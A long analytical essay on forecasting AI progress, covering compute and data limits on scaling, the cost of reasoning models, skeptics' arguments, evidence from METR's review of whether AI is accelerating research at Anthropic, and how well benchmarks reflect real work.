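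The supply of training data is hard to measure, but developers have already used much of the good text on the internet. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, larger models bring less benefit when text is scarce. Developers now make up for the shortage partly with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A computer can generate and mark endless exercises in mathematics and programming, but doing the same for contract negotiation is much harder, so RL favours some abilities over others.

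The last input is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it improves by a factor of about 3.5 a year, close to the factor of three that Ord cites. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that such gains are what make steep diminishing returns bearable, because the practical burden of scaling depends on how efficiently hardware and software do the calculation. But researchers discover better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use compute themselves. A shortage of compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well. (How much AI now speeds up this research is the next section's subject.)

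### How far can scaling go by 2030?

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, separately estimated the physical limits set by power, chip manufacturing, data and latency. Latency matters because the steps of a training run have to happen in sequence, and each takes some minimum time. The report concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, an increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. To reach it by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about 3.3 times a year from GPT-4's release. That would still be faster than some of the fastest technological expansions on record, such as mobile phone adoption in the 1980s, which doubled each year at its peak.

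Owen (2025), in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, reached a similar conclusion for Epoch AI a year later. He considered shortages of data, electrical power and investment, and found that each could be overcome on current trends.

In *AI in 2040*, a 2025 Epoch AI podcast with its researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, Edelman expected growth in training compute to slow. Training runs had been getting longer as well as larger, but a company that trains for more than about six months loses time it needs to turn the model into a product. It also ends up using outdated methods, because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Without longer runs, she expected training compute to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, down from about five.

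The podcast still put the largest run of 2030 at around 10^29 FLOP and described that as a thousand times the largest runs of the day. That does not fit well with growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year, which gives an increase of about 100 to 240 times over five years. Developers could close the gap by devoting whole data centres to a single run, which Edelman said was possible but did not expect. Companies' choices about how to use their chips therefore seem more likely to constrain the largest runs before 2030 than the technical limits that Epoch AI studied.

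### What a slowdown in inputs would do

Whitfill and colleagues turned the relation between compute and time horizon into a forecasting model. In the model, the growth rate of the time horizon is:

γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E)

- g_C is the growth rate of training compute.
- g_E is the growth rate of compute spent on experiments, which drives algorithmic progress.
- λ/β measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiments. It is smaller if new ideas get harder to find quickly.
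- γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so quadrupling every year counts as growing twice as fast as doubling every year. If training and experiments use fixed shares of a company's compute, the compute for each grows at the same rate (g_C = g_E). The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to compute's, so if compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon's does too.

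Suppose that the time horizon doubles every four months as long as compute grows fourfold a year, and that compute growth then slows. The last column gives the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026.

| Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time of the time horizon | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 months | May 2027 |
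| 2.5 times | 6 months | January 2028 |
| 2 times | 8 months | August 2028 |
| 1.5 times | 14 months | June 2030 |

If growth falls from 4 times to 2.5 times, roughly what Edelman expected for training runs, the work-month arrives eight months later, and if it falls to 1.5 times, three years later. The calculation is illustrative because it assumes that growth slows at once, whereas developers would feel a real slowdown only after they had used up the chips already on order.

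Whitfill and colleagues did a fuller version using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. The projected date for a calendar-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success the delay was seven years, because that milestone is further along the trend and more of the progress toward it happens at the slower pace. A compute slowdown therefore has the largest effect on the forecasts people care about most, those for long tasks done reliably.

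The model leaves out factors that could reduce the effect of a compute slowdown. It treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In a version that adds human researchers as a second input, a compute slowdown reduces progress less if the number of researchers keeps growing at its old pace. The model also assumes that AI systems won't speed up research without more compute.

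Recent history also fits strict proportionality poorly. METR's data suggest that time horizons have grown faster since 2024, while chip sales grew more slowly than in 2023. Perhaps developers found unusually good new methods, or perhaps they found new uses for compute that Whitfill and colleagues' data only partly cover, because those data exclude the compute used to run models for customers. Ord has developed the second explanation in most detail, and if it is right, the recent speed-up may not last.

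### Are the newer gains too expensive to last?

Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have relied on two uses of compute besides pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They train models with RL to reason step by step, and they let the models reason for longer during inference, when people use the trained models.

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated the returns to inference and RL compute from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

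Pre-training compute had grown about a hundredfold between one numbered GPT model and the next. He roughly estimated that matching the resulting gain would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute or 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

Scaling up RL was still cheap at first because developers had started with so little of it. If RL starts at 1% of the cost of pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought other companies were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from cheap RL. After that, progress from compute would have to come mostly from inference, which companies pay for again every time somebody uses the model.

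In a second essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to work out what AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced. At their most economical task lengths, OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour and Grok 4 about 40 cents, while a human software engineer cost $120. The cost rose steeply near the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. If that continues, METR's trend will increasingly describe what AI can do regardless of cost, and affordable AI will lag further behind it.

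Ord acknowledges that this evidence is weak. The chart covers few models, the correlation is loose, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, which may have been several times too high.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's analysis but argues that high prices do not last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models learn from larger ones and chips improve. At the tenfold rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

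Epoch AI also doubts the estimate for RL. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axes, and Ord had to read slopes from a few points. In a separate study of smaller models, one RL method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another, so better methods could change the figures greatly.

Falling prices are a strong objection to the idea that high costs are permanent. o3 cost $350 an hour, about three times a human's wage, and falling costs would close that gap in six to eight months. But the objection only partly answers Ord's main worry, which is about the best models when they first appear. If each new generation starts at a higher hourly price, the wait for an affordable version gets longer each time, even though every price eventually falls. Epoch AI itself warns that the decline may slow, and that small models trained on larger models' output tend to do better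 on benchmarks than elsewhere.

Later data support parts of both positions. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so the same hardware is doing more work. It also estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, which could keep prices up. But high prices need not rule out every use. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a single $100,000 query might solve a research problem that a $100 query can't, and a laboratory could well pay that much even if no ordinary business would.

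In an online discussion in 2026, Ord said he expected only a little slowing that year and appreciable slowing from 2027. He expected little in 2026 because developers still had room to enlarge RL and much new hardware was arriving. He did not expect companies to stop scaling. He was neutral on whether the scaling laws for pre-training would keep holding, since he thought extra compute could bring fewer useful gains even if they did. He thought extra compute would matter perhaps half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, but acknowledged that someone might find a new way to use compute. The long time horizons of early 2026 are compatible with this forecast, so results from the next two years will be a much better test of it than those from the past year.

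### Could more scale still leave something out?

Ord's argument is about price. Some skeptics make the more basic claim that current methods lack an ingredient no amount of compute would supply.

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the kind of program behind all these systems, generalise well to cases that resemble their training data and badly to cases that don't. On this view, scaling makes more cases familiar but doesn't fix the weakness, so the systems should remain unreliable on unfamiliar problems until developers add something else. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marcus expects the first AGI to combine deep learning, the training of large neural networks, with other techniques.

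Later results count against the strongest form of this claim. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover for themselves, rose from under 1% to over 60% within six months in 2026 on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard setup. Marcus can reply that developers may have trained on similar games, which outsiders usually can't check, or that today's systems are no longer just scaled-up language models, because they use RL, search and software tools. The second reply protects his claim about pure scaling but weakens it as a forecast, because if developers have already begun to add what was missing, the claim gives little reason to expect slow progress now. Marcus could make it more useful by naming a class of problems that systems with RL and tools will still fail in 2028.

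Yann LeCun thinks that AI needs a model of the physical world, learned largely from watching it, so that it can predict what its actions will do. He thinks text contains too little of this knowledge. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that even a far larger GPT trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering questions about this example correctly.

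LeCun was wrong about how much physics people write down. But a system that can describe a table correctly may still be unable to clear one, and his broader prediction is that systems built around language will not give robots the everyday competence of an animal or a small child. METR's chart can't test that prediction because its tasks all happen on a computer. If LeCun is right, it would matter a good deal for forecasts about all human work, but skeptics could still be wrong about jobs that require little physical skill, such as software engineering and accounting. LeCun also differs from Marcus about the remedy, as he expects that deep learning can produce AGI, though not in the form of a language model.

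Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stress that AI models learn little during use. A new employee improves over months by getting feedback on mistakes. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so it improves little with experience, apart from whatever notes it can consult. Patel argued in a 2025 essay that this is why models that seem brilliant in conversation are so hard to use as employees, and he guessed that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by about 2032. The argument implies that without such learning, AI will remain poor at jobs that depend on accumulated context, however well it does on self-contained tests.

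This seems the best supported of the three. METR found a large gap between contractors and the regular maintainers of its code, which suggests how much experience on a project matters, and the AI systems performed more like the contractors. Since then, developers have given models longer working memories and files for notes, and time horizons have kept growing. But each attempt in METR's tests starts fresh, so the tests do not measure learning from one job to the next. A direct test would be to give an AI system a hundred jobs in a row at the same company, then check whether it does the last ten better than the first ten and how any improvement compares with a person's.

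Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how hard it would be to make AI systems learn on the job. Some cited the researcher Steven Byrnes, who believes developers can't turn a system trained by imitation into one that truly keeps learning. Others thought the obstacle was mostly commercial. Developers replace their models every few months, so a company that had let its copy learn for half a year would have to start again with the next version. These readers expect developers to take on the problem once ordinary scaling brings smaller gains. Another reader noted that a system that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would be useless as an apprentice, because somebody would have to correct it hundreds of times before it changed its behaviour. On that view, progress toward learning on the job might bring little benefit until it was nearly complete.

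### Will new methods arrive in time?

Many believers accept that AGI may need new methods. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how much this would delay it. Using Lindy's law again, he estimates that an advance as large as the transformer, which is nine years old, has a 25% chance of appearing within three years. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which is sixteen years old, has the same chance of appearing within about five years. Even someone who is sure that AI needs a new foundation therefore can't dismiss the possibility of AGI by the early 2030s.

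He adds that a new method could use the computing power developers already have. Chatbots took five years to follow the transformer mainly because developers first had to build up that power. He also expects companies to look seriously for new methods only when the old ones stop producing gains. If scaling stalled, he thinks they would try the many proposals researchers have already made, and progress would resume after a few months of confusion.

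The arrival of reasoning models is the best evidence for this. In late 2024, Marcus and several technology executives had good grounds to say that larger models were bringing smaller gains. But OpenAI had just released o1, and training for reasoning kept raising benchmark scores for at least two more years, so anyone who had extrapolated the slowdown in pre-training would have been badly wrong.

Skeptics reply that this argument depends on inventions nobody has made yet. Alexander's own estimate of a 25% chance within three to five years leaves a 75% chance of a longer wait. The same rule puts the median wait at nine years for an advance comparable to the transformer and sixteen for one comparable to deep learning. These estimates refute the claim that AGI is too distant to think about, but they don't support a believer who expects it by 2030 while conceding that current methods fall short.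 As Ge and colleagues argue, a trend made of separate breakthroughs lasts only while the breakthroughs keep coming.

The weakest part of the reply is the idea that companies can replace the current approach with an existing alternative. It assumes that one of the existing proposals works and that developers can recognise it within months. LeCun has promoted his alternative for years, and it has not displaced language models, though Alexander can reply that companies have had little reason to spend heavily on it while the old approach still brings returns. RL for reasoning was also unusually easy to adopt, because developers could add it to models they already had at almost no extra cost. A new architecture that had to be trained from scratch would be slower and more expensive to test.

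Still, a missing ingredient would not guarantee slow progress. Ord points out in *The Scaling Paradox* that people become intelligent without reading the whole internet, which means much more efficient ways of learning must be possible. If someone finds one after the industry has built data centres hundreds of times larger than today's, the jump in capability could be very sudden. If skeptics are right that something is missing, they should therefore expect AGI later on average but be less certain of getting much warning.

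## Is progress speeding up because AI helps to build AI?

If today's methods lack something, researchers have to invent it, and until recently those researchers were all human. Many believers expect AI to do a growing share of this work. Each model would then help its developer build a better one sooner, and progress would speed up even if spending on people and computers grew no faster than before. In the extreme form, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and train their own successors without human help.

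AI companies use AI in their research. Skeptics and believers disagree about how much it speeds up that research and whether the speedup can compound.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density continued to double because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

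A feedback loop in AI research sustains itself only if each gain in AI's research ability speeds up research more than the rising difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Suppose each doubling of AI's research ability multiplies the speed of research by u and the amount of research needed for the next doubling by v. Each doubling then takes v/u times as long as the one before.

The table shows an invented case in which v is 1.5, the first doubling takes 12 months, and nothing else changes.

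| Effect of each doubling on research speed (u) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 times | 12 months | 15 months | 19 months | 23 months |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |

When u is 1.2, AI helps but progress still slows, because the help grows more slowly than the difficulty. When u is 2, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Something else would limit real progress first, such as the time an experiment takes to run, but progress could be extremely fast until then.

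In practice, compute and staff grow too. If they grow exponentially and the loop is too weak to sustain itself, progress settles at a steady pace, 1/(1 − f) times what it would be without AI's help, where f = log u / log v is the strength of the loop. The loop becomes self-sustaining when f reaches 1. When u is 1.2, f is 0.45 and progress is 1.8 times as fast. AI could therefore almost double the pace of progress permanently without a runaway, so evidence of a doubling isn't enough to show that a runaway has begun.

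### An earlier speed-up

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted the following months, mainly the next six. It then added the next data point and repeated this.

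Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the trend best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

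This is good evidence that progress sped up, but not that AI caused it. The change came in 2024, when AI systems could not yet do much of a researcher's job, and it coincided with a new training method. The measures that show the speedup also mostly test programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

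### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

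Using the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

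The 95% interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted about equally well.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Part of the reasoning, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it has lasted so long.

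In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people, although it may soon do more of the work on its own.

Anthropic employees' claim to be 12 times as productive with AI could be sincere even if AI has only doubled their overall speed. Suppose AI makes 60% of a project ten times faster but does not speed up the other 40%, such as waiting for a training run. The project then takes 46% as long as before, so it is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project could not be more than 2.5 times as fast.

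METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on staff surveys. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in the report.

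Code output is a less subjective measure than a survey, but it is hard to convert into research output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. But Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him. The assumption looks doubtful because AI makes it easy to write long programs and to try things that nobody would have bothered with before.

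Outsiders can't check METR's most important reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted, among other things, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

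The redactions matter most for claims about the future. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but readers have to take this view on trust. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in, and it isn't confident in its final view.

### Had Anthropic already doubled its pace?

Anthropic has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it still reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

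The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but adds that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's complaint that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

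An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Anthropic's September statement and METR's November estimate are therefore compatible, especially as "sustained" sets a higher bar and METR included newer models. But "not yet by a factor of 2" made the threshold seem further away than it was, since Anthropic's own central estimate was almost 2.

### Acceleration or a slow start?

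METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterward look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

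The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. The 2024 speed-up in the ECI was a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models led the field at the time. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, and afterward its scores again rose in a nearly straight line. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning as OpenAI had, only a year later. Nobody had credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants weren't good enough in 2024.

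This explanation also fits the figure of 1.4, since the record for all developers before October 2025 already includes OpenAI's faster period. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation works only if Anthropic was late to scale up that kind of training. METR saw internal data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the current speed-up. That counts against nostalgebraist's explanation for October 2026, but much less for late 2025, when METR thinks other causes were also important.

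A new training method would make the trend line steeper once, and the line might flatten again as the method's easy gains ran out, whereas a feedback loop in which AI increasingly helps to build AI would keep making it steeper. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, but a single year of scores is too little data to distinguish a straight line from a slight curve.

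Most of the recent scores also come from models the public has never used. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explains that its figure is higher because it added newer, unreleased models.

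A jump and a lasting change of pace could also have happened together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well. At that rate, progress that used to take two years would take almost 15 months, instead of the 12 or 13 that METR's estimate implies. This was one person's informal exercise, done with Claude's help, but it shows how much the estimated acceleration depends on how an analyst treats one model.

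An industry can seem to speed up because a different company takes the lead. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share would make the total grow faster even if neither company sped up. Revenue is only a loose guide to capability, but scores at the frontier can mislead in the same way.

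METR's other main warning is that the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check. Research also involves choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting ambiguous results. If AI improves quickly at writing and running experiments but slowly at choosing them, human judgement will become the bottleneck and the loop will weaken. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there is evidence that growth in AECI scores has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure in public models.

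### How strong is the loop?

The writer Ramez Naam argued the skeptical case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), estimating that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger for the loop to take off. If his measure of strength corresponds to f in the formula above, f is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI's help makes progress only 11% to 25% faster.

That was close to what some people who took the loop seriously had expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR had also thought a large acceleration unlikely, because returns to research diminish and so much progress depends on compute. Other inputs would have had to grow very fast to compensate.

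METR's findings give another rough estimate of f. The calculation below takes three possible speed-ups at Anthropic, attributes 80% of each gain to AI, and works out how strong the loop would have to be to produce it.

| Speed-up at Anthropic | Speed-up from AI alone | Strength of the loop (f) | Increase needed for a self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low) | 1.24 times | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
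| 1.9 times (central) | 1.72 times | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| 3 times (high) | 2.6 times | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

Naam's estimate matches the low end of METR's range. At the central figure, the loop would have to be about two and a half times stronger to sustain itself, which is a much smaller gap but still a gap. METR's evidence therefore suggests that Naam underestimated the loop, at least at Anthropic, without showing that he was wrong to think it falls short. (In November, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a separate argument, that AI does much worse on real work than its benchmark scores imply.)

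These numbers depend on two assumptions that may not hold. The formula assumes that progress has settled at a steady pace, though AI has become really useful to researchers only recently. It also assumes that f is fixed, which favors the skeptics because a loop that is too weak today would then stay too weak. But f could rise as AI learns to do more kinds of research, or fall if people or experiments become the bottleneck.

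In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and METR found that AI could not yet contribute on its own to the most important parts of model training. The first quarter of the work may also have been the easiest to hand over, so it may be a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

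The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point to rising research inputs. If a field needs ever more researchers and computers just to keep up its pace, as chipmaking did, then AI's help may only offset the growing difficulty, and progress will look no faster than before. This objection is strong if AI research gets harder about as fast as chip research did, but weaker if AI can stand in for the missing researchers, because a company can run many more copies of a model than it could hire people. Even then, the copies would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

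### How a forecast can contain its own answer

Forecasters can also include the loop in the shape of the curve they choose. Eli Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic published the timelines model behind *AI 2027* in April 2025. It estimated when AI would match the best programmers at an AI company while working faster and more cheaply. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizon. It gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and it separately accounted for AI speeding up research along the way.

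Those two assumptions are easy to confuse. Even without feedback, time horizons could grow superexponentially if going from one-year to two-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-week to two-week tasks. Feedback would make that growth even faster.

The physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the model at length in June 2025. He mainly objected that the superexponential curve largely determined the answer. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take d / (1 − 0.9), or 10d, months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting value.

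The table shows how long each kind of growth would take to reach a horizon of 125 working years (250,000 hours). It leaves out any extra speed-up from AI's help with research.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90 months | 39 months |
| 9 seconds | 120 months | 42 months |
| 0.09 seconds | 149 months | 44 months |

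An AI that starts with a time horizon 10,000 times shorter takes five years longer to reach the same target if doubling times are constant, but only about four months longer if they shrink. A forecast with shrinking doubling times therefore barely depends on its starting data. titotal also objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had too little empirical support for the curve with shrinking doubling times and that it matched past time horizons poorly.

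Lifland conceded some errors in the model but defended superexponential growth. An AI that could do any task people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. If AI can reach that level, its horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. He also said the group's forecasts were based on judgement as well as the model.

The reply shows that the curve should eventually bend upward, if AI gets that far, but it doesn't show when. The bend could start at a horizon of one day or of ten years, and the argument gives no reason to choose 10% per doubling over any other figure. titotal's criticism of the forecast's precision therefore still holds, even though his arithmetic doesn't show that growth will stay exponential.

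In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one designed to represent the research process itself, including compute, human researchers and AI's help. The new model forecast full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In the new model, later doublings of the time horizon can still require less progress than earlier ones. METR's central estimate for Anthropic suggests that the AI Futures Project may have lowered its expectations for AI's early help too much, although the new model's forecasts also depend on how quickly that help grows.

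Some readers of METR's chart have claimed that time horizons already follow a hyperbola, which would put the date of an infinite horizon within a few years. METR's original data counted against a hyperbola. Epoch AI later included a hyperbola among its eight curves. Across the three measures that had sped up, the hyperbola predicted held-out scores less well than the pair of straight lines did. Several other curves that bend upward also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. The date when a hyperbola reaches infinity is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how sharply the last few points bend, which METR measures worst.

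## Does a rising benchmark trend mean rising ability at real work?

The curves in the last few sections all show test scores. Employers pay for finished work, so a forecast about jobs also depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people take it to measure. A written driving test has some construct validity as a measure of driving ability, because people who fail it probably drive worse, but someone with a perfect score may still be unable to park.

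A benchmark can overstate both how good AI is at real work today and how fast AI is getting better at it. Skeptics have strong evidence for the first, but their evidence for the second, which matters more to a forecast, is newer and much thinner.

### How test tasks differ from jobs

Most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, as Lee points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Tasks at work often depend on other tasks or other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goal changes halfway through, or colleagues disagree about whether the result is good.

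Kwa and colleagues listed several such differences when they introduced METR's time horizon, and Witkin uses their list as evidence against the benchmark in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or judgements of value. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require the AI to use a scarce resource sparingly, and very few penalise a single mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

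That goes too far. Each of these differences probably makes the tests easier than real work, so the measured horizons are too long. But the trend would overstate progress only if AI were improving more slowly at the skills the tests leave out, and the list gives no evidence about that.

Of the differences between benchmark tasks and real work, automatic scoring is the most likely to affect the rate of improvement. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored automatically, and benchmarks contain the same kind of task. The blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* argues that the most important question about a month-long task is whether a reliable test can check the answer. It predicts that AI will succeed half the time within five years on month-long tasks that have such a test, but much software work has none.

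The human times should also be read with care because they come from people new to each task. METR acknowledges that an expert would probably be faster. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. If that gap is typical, someone familiar with the work would need only 7 to 24 minutes for a task that takes a newcomer two hours. Comparing AI with newcomers is fair in that the AI is also new to the task, but a company considering giving work to an AI already employs people who know that work.

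### Succeeding half the time

METR's best-known chart is based on a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from an accountant. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that this rate "does not address reliable performance".

Time horizons for 80% success are shorter, by a factor that varies between models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and are based on METR's original tasks.

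| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | about 4 hours | 4 |

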